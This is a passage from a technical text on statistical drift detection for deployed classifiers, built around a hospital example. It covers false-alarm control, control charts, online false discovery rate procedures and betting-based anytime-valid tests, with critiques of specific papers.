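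The per-batch rate indicates how much work false alarms will cause, which may be all that matters if a nurse can check an alarm in five minutes. The stream-wide probability matters more when an alarm has serious consequences, such as taking the classifier out of use.

A false alarm can come well before the average run length. With an average run length of 1,000 batches, the chance of a false alarm within 1,000 batches is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. For long run lengths, the chance within m batches is about 1 − exp(−m / average run length). *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) applies this formula to a detector for heart-attack patients. The detector's average run length is 180 measurements, which gives a 28% chance of a false alarm within the first 60. To keep the chance within m batches at 5%, the average run length has to be about 19.5 times m. Some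 designers therefore set the detector's limit from the chance of a false alarm within a given period. *Controlling the EWMA S^2 control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) allows a 25% chance in the first 1,000 samples, which corresponds to an average run length of about 3,450 when the normal variance is known.

The formula 1/α also requires independence. Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Statistical process control via p-values*, proved a weaker bound that holds without it. By the union bound, the chance of a false alarm before night m is at most (m − 1)α, so the run lasts at least m nights with probability at least 1 − (m − 1)α. Adding these probabilities over all m for which they are positive gives

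average run length ≥ (1 + 1/α) / 2,

which is 10.5 nights at α = 0.05. A monitor whose alarms come exactly 20 nights apart, starting on a random night, reaches this minimum. The bound rises to 1/α if each test keeps its level whatever happened on earlier nights. Nguyen and Wang count tests against a shared reference sample among those that meet this condition, but a reference sample that is unusual by chance can raise the false-alarm rate on every night.

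The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms so far, with the share set to zero when there are no alarms. It indicates how far to trust an alarm. Without a correction it can be high, as in the earlier hospital example, where roughly nine in ten alarms were false. In simulations in *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022), testing at level 0.05 gave a false discovery rate of 65% when 1% of the null hypotheses were false.

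### Bonferroni corrections and spending

With Bonferroni's correction for 14 features, the hospital tests each feature at 0.05/14, or 0.0036. By the union bound, the chance of any false alarm that night is at most 5%, however the features depend on each other. To keep the same 5% limit over 30 nights, the hospital would test a single feature at 0.0017 each night, or each of 14 features at 0.00012.

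If the tests are independent, Šidák's correction uses the exact formula instead of the union bound. For 14 features, it gives a per-test threshold of 1 − 0.95^(1/14), or 0.00366 instead of 0.00357. The gain is too small to justify assuming independence.

When several features change at once, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds more of them than Bonferroni does. It sorts the 14 p-values, finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest is at most i · 0.05/14, and rejects the i smallest. If the three smallest are 0.002, 0.006 and 0.009 and the rest are large, it flags all three features, while Bonferroni flags only the first. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the false discovery rate among the features tested that night at or below 0.05 if the p-values are independent or positively dependent. For arbitrary dependence, the Benjamini–Yekutieli version divides the level by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/14, or about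 3.25.

Bonferroni's correction needs a known number of tests, and a stream has no fixed end. The hospital can instead spend the level over time, using levels α₁, α₂, … that add up to α. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, one choice is

αₜ = 6α / (π² t²).

The union bound then limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to α, however long the stream lasts, and this too holds under any dependence. But the levels fall quickly. At α = 0.05, the test has level 0.03 on the first night, 0.00003 on night 30, and 0.0000002 on night 365.

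The next table shows how much power the test loses when it checks whether the share of patients over 65 has risen from 30% to 36%.

| Rule | Level on night 30 | Power | Guarantee under any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 57% | per-batch rate only |
| Average run length of 365 nights | 0.0027 | 21% | average of at least 183 nights |
| Bonferroni over 30 nights | 0.0017 | 17% | yes |
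| Bonferroni over 365 nights | 0.00014 | 5% | yes |
| Spending with 6α / (π² t²) | 0.00003 | 3% | yes |

If the change is permanent, the test with a yearly Bonferroni correction takes about 18 nights on average to detect it, instead of two.

Very small significance levels also make p-values harder to compute. A permutation test needs at least 8,399 shuffles to reach the level for 14 features over 30 nights, and about 4.4 million to reach the spending level on night 365. Large-sample formulas, such as the chi-square approximation in the test of Lan Luo and colleagues, are least reliable at such levels.

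Spending also loses power when there are many real effects. Robertson and colleagues reanalysed 172,328 tests of whether switching off a gene changes a trait in mice. Spending detected 795 effects, compared with 4,158 for a fixed level of 0.0001 and 12,907 for Benjamini–Hochberg, which needs all the p-values at once.

More powerful ways to bound the probability of any false alarm in the stream usually need stronger assumptions. According to *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024), existing methods of this kind are guaranteed to work only when the p-values are independent or depend only on their near neighbours. The online fallback procedure, which passes the significance level of rejected hypotheses on to later tests, is valid under any dependence, but Robertson and colleagues report that it is usually only slightly more powerful than alpha-spending.

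A simpler alternative is to renew the budget every year. The hospital tests each night at 0.05/365 and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm per year instead of over the monitor's whole life. The power stays at 5% instead of falling towards zero. Nguyen and Wang's bound gives an average run length of at least ten years under any dependence.

### Control charts and their limits

Factories have long monitored production with control charts, which track a statistic over time and raise an alarm when it crosses a limit, usually three standard deviations from the mean. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) considers a factory that checks 30 groups of items per hour. If the group means are normal and independent, the false-alarm rate is 0.0027 per group, and the average run length until a false alarm is about 370 groups, or 12.3 hours. The same chart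 on a nightly statistic would give about one false alarm a year. The paper's data are autocorrelated, and it rejects classical charts for this factory because they would stop production far too often.

A chart that combines observations over time can detect smaller changes. Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, applied one to a classifier's errors. Let Xₜ be 1 if the classifier is wrong about observation t and 0 if it is right. The chart keeps the weighted average

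Zₜ = (1 − λ) Zₜ₋₁ + λ Xₜ,

with λ = 0.2, and the plain error rate p̂ of all observations so far. It raises an alarm when

Zₜ > p̂ + L · √( p̂ (1 − p̂) · λ/(2 − λ) · (1 − (1 − λ)^(2t)) ).

The square root is the standard deviation of Zₜ when nothing has changed. With an error rate of 10%, this standard deviation settles at 0.1. If Zₜ is 0.1, two wrong predictions in a row raise it to 0.42, and a third raises it to 0.54.

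The control limit L determines the average run length, but no simple formula connects them. The formula 1/α does not apply because successive values of Z share most of their data. Ross and colleagues simulated the chart for many error rates, found the L that gives the desired run length for each, and fitted a polynomial in p̂. Because p̂ changes, the chart recomputes L after every observation to keep the false-alarm rate constant for any classifier. With a rival method, thresholds that gave an average run length of 600 on one dataset gave 285 on another.

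At an error rate of 10%, the printed polynomials give L = 2.15 for an average run length of 100, 3.36 for 400, and 1.91 for 1,000. A longer run length requires a higher limit, so the last polynomial must contain a mistake. Anyone who uses this chart should first simulate the limits again.

The run length here is the number of observations, not batches. With 300 patients a day, an average run length of 400 would give a false alarm on most days. For one false alarm a year, the hospital would need an average run length of about 110,000 patients, far above the printed values. The simulations also assume independent errors. The chart needs the true label of every patient, so the hospital's chart would run two days behind.

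Ross and colleagues also tested how the run length affects a classifier that restarts after every alarm. When the change came after 50 observations in one synthetic dataset, a linear classifier reached 63% accuracy with a run length of 100 and 59% with 600. When the change came after 200 observations, it reached 71% with both. The shorter run length helped when the change came early because there was little time for false alarms before it.

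### Overlapping windows

The hospital could also test the latest 300 patients after each new arrival instead of once a night. Successive windows would then share 299 patients, so their statistics would be almost the same. If one window raises no alarm, the next probably won't either.

In this situation the average run length is usually far longer than 1/α. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, measured it for KS tests on normally distributed data, with a reference sample of 3,000, a level of 1/1,000, and a window that moved forward one observation at a time. The average run length was 11 times the nominal 1,000 with a window of 100, and 72 times with a window of 500.

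Even with the overlap, each test rejects with probability 1/1,000, so there is still one false alarm per 1,000 tests on average, but the false alarms come in clusters. With a window of 100, a cluster comes about once in 11,000 tests, so each contains about 11 alarms on average. If the hospital investigates each cluster once, it has less work than it planned for. But its threshold is also stricter than it needs to be, so it detects real changes later than it could.

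Using a lower threshold would correct the average run length but leave the false alarms unevenly spread. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, explain that such a detector can't raise an alarm until its first window of W observations is full. It then has a high false-alarm rate for the next W observations and a low one afterwards. Their remedy is a threshold that changes over time:

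1. Split the reference sample at random into a large comparison set and a short artificial stream of 2W − 1 observations. Repeat this many times.
2. Compute the statistic for the first full window of every artificial stream, and use the 1 − α quantile as the first threshold.
3. Discard the streams that exceeded it. Compute the next window's statistic for the remaining streams, and take the 1 − α quantile again.
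4. Continue for W thresholds, and keep the last one from then on.

Each threshold takes into account that earlier windows raised no alarm, so the false-alarm rate is α at every step and the average run length is again 1/α. In the experiments, the run lengths were within about 1% of their targets, while two earlier detectors missed theirs by 15% to 25%. On tissue scans from several hospitals, the average run length was 4,949 against a target of 5,000. The detector found a switch to a new hospital after 53 scans on average. The method requires independent observations and a reference sample much larger than the window.

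Some statistics have alternatives to simulation. *Approximation of Average Run Length of Moving Sum Algorithms Using Multivariate Probabilities* (Kar, Mehrotra and Varshney, 2009) approximates the run length of moving sums with a series and derives a bound on the error. The hospital avoids the problem if each patient belongs to only one batch.

### Online false discovery rate procedures

Spending never recovers the level it has used. Online procedures for the false discovery rate add to the budget after each alarm, because one more alarm in the denominator leaves room for more false ones in the numerator. LORD++ is a widely used example. It needs constants γ₁ ≥ γ₂ ≥ … that add up to 1, and a starting budget w₀ of at most α. If earlier alarms came at times τ₁ < τ₂ < …, the level at time t is

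αₜ = w₀ γₜ + (α − w₀) γ₍ₜ₋τ₁₎ + α γ₍ₜ₋τ₂₎ + α γ₍ₜ₋τ₃₎ + …

With α = 0.05, w₀ = 0.025, γₜ = 6/(π² t²) and alarms on nights 20 and 28, the level on night 30 is 0.0078, compared with 0.00003 under spending. Without another alarm, it falls to 0.00026 by night 40.

The guarantee depends on how the p-values are related. Javanmard and Montanari (2016), in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, proved it for a class of such rules when the p-values of true null hypotheses are independent of all others. Fisher (2021), in *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON*, extended it to positive dependence, provided that each p-value remains valid given the information used to set its level. Fisher also shows that a p-value meeting this condition must be independent of that information unless it wastes power. *e-GAI* (2025) notes that p-values are rarely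 independent or positively dependent in practice, and gives the time dependence of stock prices as an example.

Correlation between tests doesn't always push the false discovery rate above its target. Robertson and Wason (2018), in *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research*, simulated test statistics with correlations of 0.5 and −0.5 and found that LORD did not exceed its target. SAFFRON, a variant that estimates how many null hypotheses are true, exceeded its target in two-sided tests when few null hypotheses were false. The excess grew as the number of tests rose from 100 to 1,000.

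For overlapping windows, *Asynchronous Online Testing of Multiple Hypotheses* (2018) gives versions that ignore the outcomes of recent tests that share data with the current one. If the hospital tested the last seven nights of data every night, an alarm would add to the budget only after about a week, so the significance levels would be smaller until then.

Other procedures hold under any dependence. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) proves this for LOND, a rule that multiplies the level by the number of past alarms plus one, if the level is also divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t:

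αₜ = α γₜ (number of past alarms + 1) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t).

On night 30 the divisor is about 4, so before the first alarm this rule has about a quarter of the level that plain spending with the same γₜ would have, and it needs three earlier alarms to catch up. The e-LOND procedure has no divisor, but it uses e-values instead of p-values. An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, and e-LOND rejects when the e-value reaches 1/αₜ. *e-GAI* criticizes e-LOND as conservative. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) gives versions of both rules that reject everything the originals do and sometimes more, and that still control the false discovery rate under any dependence.

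These procedures lose power in drift monitoring, and better formulas can't prevent this. Real changes are rare, and if nothing has changed, every alarm is false. A 5% bound on the false discovery rate is then a 5% bound on the probability of raising any alarm, so the test levels must fall much as they do under spending. Before its first alarm, LORD++ is identical to spending a budget of w₀. After a long quiet period, the level is so close to zero that the monitor misses real changes. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem, known as alpha-death.

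They propose to count past alarms less and less, by a factor δ for each step back in time. They then control the expected value of

(weighted number of false alarms) / (weighted number of alarms + η),

where η > 0 is a constant. The level now has a lower limit. With α = 0.05, δ = 0.99 and η = 1, a constant level of 0.0005 meets the requirement. If the tests are independent, this gives an average run length of 2,000 nights. The cost is a weaker guarantee, because a false alarm will now come eventually even if nothing changes.

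Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that this conflict is general. When nothing has changed, a detector with a finite average run length will certainly raise an alarm eventually, and that alarm will be false. If the hospital stops to report at the first alarm, the false discovery rate of its report is therefore 100%, even if the average run length is 10,000.

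Many alarms in succession cause the opposite problem. If the laboratory's new test makes the monitor reject correctly on each of nights 21 to 30, LORD++ sets the level for night 31 at about 0.047. If the hospital fixes the cause that day, the next tests still run at almost the uncorrected level. Robertson and colleagues call this piggybacking, and forgetting old alarms reduces it. The hospital should also count the ten rejections as one alarm, since they have one cause.

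The false discovery rate is more useful for many streams, such as when the hospital group monitors 200 classifiers and wants to know which ones to examine. If the group sets an average run length for each stream, it roughly controls the number of false alarms per month, but not the share of alarms that are false. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) warns that procedures that control this share at all times can be slow to detect late changes, because their thresholds keep rising.

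Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a compromise called error over patience, which divides the false discovery rate at the time of the report by the expected monitoring time. If the group accepts a false discovery rate of 10% and expects to report within 30 nights on average, it bounds this ratio at 0.1/30, or about 0.0033 per night. This bound also guarantees an average run length of at least 300 nights until the first false alarm in any of the 200 streams. The streams may depend on each other, but the evidence for each must remain valid when the decision to stop uses data from all of them.

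## Tests that stay valid however often one looks

Level spending bounds the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but each night's test becomes stricter and ignores the evidence from earlier nights. An anytime-valid test instead accumulates evidence across nights in one running number and raises an alarm when that number is large enough. Its false-alarm bound covers all looks at the data together, so the hospital never has to decide when monitoring will end. Most such tests are easiest to understand as a series of bets.

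### A betting account that should not grow

Suppose 30% of patients are over 65, and the hospital suspects that the care homes have raised the share to 36%. An imaginary bettor starts with 1 and bets the whole balance on each patient in turn. A patient over 65 multiplies the balance by 0.36/0.30, or 1.2, and any other patient multiplies it by 0.64/0.70, or about 0.914. If the share is still 30%, the average multiplier is 0.3 · 1.2 + 0.7 · 0.914 = 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain. If the share has risen to 36%, the balance tends to grow and reaches 20 after about 360 patients, a little more than one day's worth.

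Such an account is a nonnegative martingale. It never falls below zero, and its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its current value. From a start of 1, the chance that it ever reaches C is at most 1/C:

1. The bettor decides to stop as soon as the account reaches C. Stopping does not alter the expected value, which is still 1 at every later time.
2. At any time N, the account holds at least C if it has reached C by then, and at least zero otherwise.
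3. The expected value at time N is therefore at least C times the probability that the account has reached C by then. Since the expected value is 1, this probability is at most 1/C.
4. The bound is the same for every N, so it also holds for a stream without end.

This is Ville's inequality, from 1939. If the hospital raises an alarm when the account reaches 20, the probability of a false alarm anywhere in the stream is at most 5%, even if the hospital checks after every patient.

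*Who Drifted* (2026) compared a betting test of this kind with common practice on streams of grades that one language model gave to the outputs of others. It reports that a rolling-window test, repeated after every observation at level 0.05, raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another. The betting test kept its false alarm rate within its set level. A classical detector with a calibrated threshold did too, but it needed 295 observations to detect a synthetic change that the betting test detected in 120.

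Each multiplier must average 1 given the past, which is a stronger condition than averaging 1 without regard to the past. Suppose a single coin toss sets every multiplier to 2 or every multiplier to 0. Each multiplier averages 1, but after seven steps the account is at 128 with probability one half. *Conformal e-testing* (2020) warns that its products of multipliers are not true martingales for this reason.

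The hospital's bet has a more basic problem, because its odds assume that the old share was exactly 30%. That figure is only an estimate from the October sample, with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. If the true share was 31% all along, the chance that the account ever reaches 20 is about 14% instead of 5%. A safer bet would use an outcome whose odds are known whatever the distribution of the data.

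### The detector of Rachel Luo and coauthors

Rachel Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, get such an outcome by guessing which of two observations is newer. This is not the Luo who wrote the screening test for regression. They argue that batch tests used online lose either their guarantee or much of their efficiency. The hospital's nightly tests had this problem, raising too many false alarms without a correction and losing almost all their power with spending.

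The detector is for robots that repeat a task, such as aircraft that taxi down a runway many times. Each run, called an episode, supplies one observation.

1. The program splits the past observations into a randomly chosen held-back set, an older set and a more recent set.
2. It trains a neural network on shuffled pairs, each with one older and one more recent observation, to predict which is the more recent.
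3. When a new observation arrives, the program pairs it with a random observation from the held-back set, and the network predicts which of the two is new.
4. A correct prediction increases the account and a wrong one reduces it. If the account reaches 100, the program raises an alarm.
5. Otherwise the new observation joins the more recent set, the program trains the network a little further, and the cycle repeats.

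If nothing has changed, the network is right with probability one half, however well or badly it was trained. The proof fixes the two values in the pair but not their order. If the observations are exchangeable, both orders are equally likely. The network receives the same two values in either case, so it gives the same answer, which is right for exactly one order.

Let Sₙ be the number of correct predictions among the first n. The account is

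Mₙ = e^(t·Sₙ) / (½ + ½eᵗ)ⁿ,

and Rachel Luo and colleagues use t = 1. A correct prediction then multiplies the account by e/1.859, or 1.462, and a wrong one by 1/1.859, or 0.538. The average of the two is 1. With a threshold of 100, the bound on the false-alarm probability is 1%.

Thirteen correct predictions in a row raise an alarm, since twelve bring the account only to 1.462¹² ≈ 95, short of the required 100. The natural logarithm of the account grows on average by the network's accuracy minus 0.62 per observation, and it has to reach 4.6. At an accuracy of 80%, an alarm therefore takes about 26 observations, and below about 62% the logarithm falls on average. For a known accuracy a, the account grows fastest if it is multiplied by 2a after a correct prediction and by 2(1 − a) after a wrong one, so the factor 1.462 is best suited to an accuracy of 73%.

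| Accuracy of the network | Observations to reach 100 with t = 1 | With the best bet for that accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 | 7 |
| 80% | 26 | 24 |
| 70% | 58 | 56 |
| 60% | no steady growth | 229 |
| 53% | no steady growth | about 2,600 |

The last row is the hospital's case. If the share of patients over 65 rises from 30% to 36% and nothing else changes, even the best guess about which of two patients is newer is right only 53% of the time. With t = 1, the probability that the detector ever raises an alarm is only about 3%. The detector works for changes that are visible in a single pair of observations. It also compares only inputs, so it can't detect pure real drift.

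### Aircraft at dusk and a docking robot

The main experiment used a flight simulator in which an aircraft uses a camera to follow a runway's centre line. Rachel Luo and colleagues simulated 1,000 taxi runs over a day and took one random image from each. The 639 images from before 5 pm were the past data, with 213 held back, and the 361 evening images then arrived in time order. The baselines were two conformal test martingales, a related method explained in the next pages. One measured how unusual an image was by its distance to the nearest other image, and the other used distances between features from a pretrained network.

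| Detector | Average evening runs before the alert | Missed changes in 100 trials | Average time of the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency network | 14.45 | 0 | 5:12 pm |
| Conformal martingale on images | 161.18 | 34 | 7:25 pm |
| Conformal martingale on features | 37.44 | 1 | 5:30 pm |

A steering system trained on morning images consistently ran off the runway after about 6:20 pm, and both the recency detector and the stronger baseline gave warning before then. The claimed speedup of "up to 11x" is relative to the weaker baseline, and against the stronger one it is 2.6x. The average of 14.45 runs is close to the minimum of 13, so the network must have been right about 95% of the time. Its task was probably easier because it had already learned to tell morning from afternoon, and the evening light continued the same trend.

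In a second experiment, which had no such trend, the camera was normal for the first 200 runs and slightly askew in every run after that. The detector found the shift in all 100 trials, on average 21.8 runs after the change, and raised no false alarm in 100 trials with the normal camera. In a separate test with 300 unchanged streams, it raised two false alarms, a rate of 0.67%. That rate is within the 1% bound, but two alarms in 300 streams are compatible with any true rate from about 0.1% to 2.4%.

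The hardware experiment used a robot that floats almost without friction on a granite table and docks at a visual target. After each episode, the team stuck another white strip over the target. The detector raised an alert at episode 21, and the robot first failed to dock at episode 30. Neither baseline had raised an alert by then. The experiment was a single sequence of episodes, so it demonstrates the detector but does not measure its speed.

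The recency detector gave the quickest alert for 13 of 15 kinds of artificial damage to images in CIFAR-100 and for 9 of 15 in CIFAR-10. For JPEG compression on CIFAR-10, it needed 316 observations, compared with 36 for the conformal martingale on features. Images of that size look almost the same before and after compression, so a small network has little to learn from.

### When the program draws the same held-back point again

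The proof that the network is right half the time covers only a single pair. The bound on the account requires the network to be right with probability one half given all the earlier outcomes, and this condition fails if the program uses a held-back point more than once.

In the extreme case, a single point is held back and the network always picks the larger value as the new one. If the network has been right k times in a row, the held-back point is the smallest of k + 1 values. The next prediction is wrong only if the next observation is even smaller, which has probability 1/(k + 2). The network is therefore right with probability (k + 1)/(k + 2), not one half. Thirteen straight successes have probability 1/14 instead of 1/8,192, and the account eventually reaches 100 in about 40% of unchanged streams.

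Rachel Luo and colleagues make the error in their second lemma, where they claim that the account is a martingale for any exchangeable sequence of right and wrong predictions. The copied coin toss is a counterexample, since its outcomes are exchangeable and each is right with probability one half. In their proof, they correctly treat the outcomes as independent given a hidden success rate, but they never update the likely value of that rate as outcomes accumulate.

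Reusing held-back points weakens the bound only slightly when there are many of them. If a fixed network ranks images by a single score, its accuracy against 213 held-back images differs from 50% by about 2 percentage points, depending on which images they are, and this raises the bound from 1% to roughly 1.3%. In the evening experiment the alerts came after about 14 draws, so repeats were rare. A program that uses each held-back point only once keeps the exact bound, because the two members of a fresh pair are interchangeable given everything that came before. But it runs out of points. At 300 patients a day, 3,000 October records would last ten days even if none were needed for training.

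Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, solve the problem for a reference sample of any size n. The reference values divide the number line into n + 1 gaps. Before monitoring starts, a new observation is equally likely to fall into each gap. Later, the probability that observation number t falls into gap j is

(1 + number of earlier observations in gap j) / (n + t).

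A gap that already contains several observations is probably wide. With n = 1, this gives the (k + 1)/(k + 2) above. The wealth of a bettor who uses these odds is an exact martingale however often the reference is reused, so Ville's inequality applies again.

### Conformal test martingales

The older approach avoids a fixed reference altogether. Vovk and coauthors introduced it in 2003, and Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, reviews it. Each observation gets a score s for how strange it looks, such as the size of the model's prediction error. The conformal p-value of the n-th observation is

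pₙ = (number of i ≤ n with sᵢ > sₙ + uₙ · number of i ≤ n with sᵢ = sₙ) / n,

where uₙ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. An unusually strange observation gets a p-value near zero.

If the observations are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Exchangeability means that, given the set of all n values, every order is equally likely, so the last value is equally likely to have any rank. Whatever the last value is, the remaining n − 1 are still in random order, so the value before it is equally likely to have any rank among them. The same argument applies to each earlier value, back to the first.

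The bettor can therefore use any function of p that is nonnegative and averages 1 over the interval. Ho and Wechsler (2012), in *On the Detection of Concept Changes in Time-Varying Data Stream*, multiply the account by 0.92 · p^(−0.08). A p-value of 0.01 gives a multiplier of 1.33, one of 0.5 gives 0.97, and the account grows when p is below 0.35. They tested this on simulated streams of 100,000 points with a change every 1,000 points. Lowering the threshold from 100 to 4 made the alarms come sooner but reduced the share that were correct from almost all to about 80%.

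The bets can depend only on the p-values. According to *Betting on Moments* (2026), the value of a betting account that may use the full data and is still a martingale under every exchangeable distribution almost surely never changes. Reducing each observation to its rank makes a useful bet possible but also limits what the test can find. The score determines which changes make observations look strange.

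In *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), Vovk and coauthors proposed the account as a signal for retraining. On wine quality data, three such accounts grew to about 10⁷⁰ after the distribution changed. The account grew fastest for the model whose accuracy fell most.

This evidence comes from an abrupt change after a long reference period, which is the easiest case. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested harder cases with a classifier whose error rises when one class becomes more common. When the stream followed the new distribution from its first observation, none of 50 accounts grew, because a test of exchangeability can't detect a change that happened before it started. When 100 unchanged observations came first, many accounts still failed to detect the change. They also simulated two slow drifts, only one of which hurt accuracy, and the accounts looked much the same in both.

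The standard conformal test can miss changes because it adds every new observation to its comparison set. After 100 old and 100 changed observations, half of the set follows the new distribution, and changed observations no longer look unusual. Kuang and Xia avoid this by comparing new observations with a fixed reference set. With 1,000 reference values and normally distributed data, their method reached 80% detection with 10% to 42% fewer observations than the standard test. On a stream of damaged images, it needed 20 observations with 50 clean reference images, while the standard test needed 40. With 20 reference images, it needed 28 and the standard test 176.

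The basic version bets on whether new values tend to be higher or lower than the reference, and it almost never detected a change in spread. A second version, which bets on distance from the middle, detected such changes nearly every time. Averaging the two accounts gives another martingale, so the hospital can run both versions with one bound, and the average is always at least half the larger account.

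Kuang and Xia also prove a limit on how reliably any such method can detect a change. Suppose the mean of a normally distributed feature shifts by 0.05 standard deviations, and the hospital compares new patients with its 3,000 October records at level 0.05. No method that keeps its level for every distribution detects this change with probability above 86%, however long it runs, because new patients add no information about the old distribution. They also show that no useful test can keep its level for every distribution and for each particular reference sample. The bound on false alarms is therefore an average over the reference samples the hospital might have drawn, as with the screening test of Lan Luo and colleagues.

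Conformal tests also require the scores to be exchangeable whenever the data are. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines a model that adapts during use and produces the scores used to monitor it. Later scores come from a different model than earlier ones, so exchangeability can fail even if the data distribution has not changed.

### Sequential tests of a rise in risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas wanted an alarm only for harmful shifts, those that raise the model's risk by more than a tolerance ε_tol. Their test computes an upper confidence bound U on the risk from the reference sample, once. From the new data it computes a lower confidence bound Lₜ on the current risk, which it updates as labels arrive. It raises an alarm when

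Lₜ > U + ε_tol.

The lower bound must hold at all times simultaneously. One construction runs a separate betting account against each candidate value of the risk. When the account against a risk of 12% reaches 1/δ_T, for example, the program rules out 12%. Lₜ is the smallest value not yet ruled out. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the program ever rules out the true value is at most δ_T. If U fails with probability at most δ_S, then by the union bound the probability of any false alarm over the whole stream is at most δ_S + δ_T.

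Suppose the hospital's classifier misclassified 10% of the October patients, the tolerance is 5 percentage points, and δ_S = δ_T = 0.025. U is then about 11.1%, so the lower bound has to exceed 16.1%. If the true error rate rises to 20% on the first night, the lower bound with the best possible bets passes 16.1% after about 700 patients, a little over two nights. It takes longer in practice because the bets have to adapt to the data.

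The bound holds at every time point, so labels may arrive in minibatches of any size, though waiting for a minibatch to fill delays the alarm. Correcting an ordinary test for repeated looks is less efficient. In simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas updated a normal-approximation bound every 25 observations, dividing the significance level among the updates, and the betting bound was tighter at every sample size.

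Most betting bounds assume that the new observations share one risk. If the risk keeps changing, a different bound is needed, one that covers the running average of the risk and requires only independent observations. Podkopaev and Ramdas applied this bound to handwritten digits distorted in several ways, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points and batches of 50. Only shifting the digits sideways was consistently harmful, although a person would barely notice the shift. For a model that outputs sets of labels, only the densest of three levels of artificial fog reduced coverage by more than the tolerance.

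*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* replaces the missing errors with predictions from a second model, which estimates the first model's error from the inputs. The second model only has to tell large errors from small ones. The method uses labelled reference data to pick a cutoff for the predicted error so that at most 20% of the flagged observations have a small error. During monitoring, it tracks the share of flagged observations, subtracts the share that was wrongly flagged in the reference data, and compares a lower bound on the result with the reference level.

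The false-alarm theorem requires that the average share of observations that are flagged but have small errors never rises above its reference value. This is stricter than requiring the flags to stay equally reliable. Suppose the second model flags 10% of October patients and one in five of those flags is wrong, so 2% of all patients are wrongly flagged. If the care homes' residents raise the flagged share to 30% and one flag in five is still wrong, 6% of patients are wrongly flagged. The method subtracts only 2%, so it overstates the share of large errors by 4 percentage points. That can cause a false alarm if the true rise is just within the tolerance. In the experiments, the proportion of wrong flags almost always stayed below 25%, and the reported violations of the assumption were small.

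A simpler version of the method inserts the predicted errors directly into the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas. Across thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets, the version with flags detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The simpler version detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On US census data with natural differences between states and years, the version with flags detected 48% and the simpler one 1%. The second models predicted the errors poorly, with R² values of 0.10 to 0.26 in the artificial shifts, which supports the idea that rough sorting is enough. These experiments did not include pure real drift.

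Another successor, *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026), monitors calibration. For each observation, it computes the probability the model gave to values no larger than the observed one. The distribution of these probabilities changes when the model's calibration does, and a betting test detects that change with a false-alarm bound that holds over an unlimited stream. On a benchmark with three kinds of drift, its detection rates were close to those of the best existing detectors, but it was much slower to detect drift that affected only part of the input space.

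### Restarting the test at every time point

When nothing changes, a martingale's average stays constant, but a typical betting account shrinks and so takes longer to detect a later change. Short experiments do not show this delay. In the recency detector, the logarithm of the account falls by 0.12 per unchanged episode on average, so a typical account is at about 0.000006 after 100 such episodes. If the network then becomes 80% accurate, the account takes about 92 episodes to reach 100, instead of the 26 it would take without those unchanged episodes.

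The remedy is to start a new test at every time point and raise an alarm when any of them rejects. Lorden showed in 1971 that if each test alone has probability at most δ of ever rejecting an unchanged stream, the average run length is at least 1/δ. Suppose the monitor starts afresh after each alarm. Each alarm then comes from a different test, because the test that raises it began after the previous alarm. Of the n tests started in n unchanged steps, at most nδ are expected ever to reject, so the expected number of alarms is at most nδ. The alarms are therefore at least 1/δ steps apart on average. This proof requires independent observations from one distribution, so that the monitor behaves the same way after each restart.

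The program does not have to store all these accounts. If Eₜ is the multiplier at time t, two recursions do the work, as Evans and G'Sell (2021), in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, set out:

CUSUM: Rₜ = max(1, Rₜ₋₁) · Eₜ

Shiryaev–Roberts: Rₜ = (1 + Rₜ₋₁) · Eₜ

CUSUM tracks the largest account, and Shiryaev–Roberts tracks the sum of all accounts. If the data stream has not changed, the sum grows by 1 per step on average, because a new account opens with 1 at each step. Its expected value at the alarm therefore equals the expected time of the alarm, which is the average run length. An alarm requires a sum of at least C, so the average run length is at least C. The CUSUM statistic never exceeds the sum, so it has the same guarantee.

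Restarting the recency detector with C = 10,000 would give an average run length of at least 10,000 episodes. With a network that is 80% accurate, the detector would raise an alarm within about 51 episodes of a change on average, whenever the change came. The restarted detector will eventually raise a false alarm, however. *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) reports that the guarantee for restarted accounts carries over to conformal test martingales. The guarantee can fail for products of conformal e-values, whose multipliers average 1 overall but not necessarily given the past.

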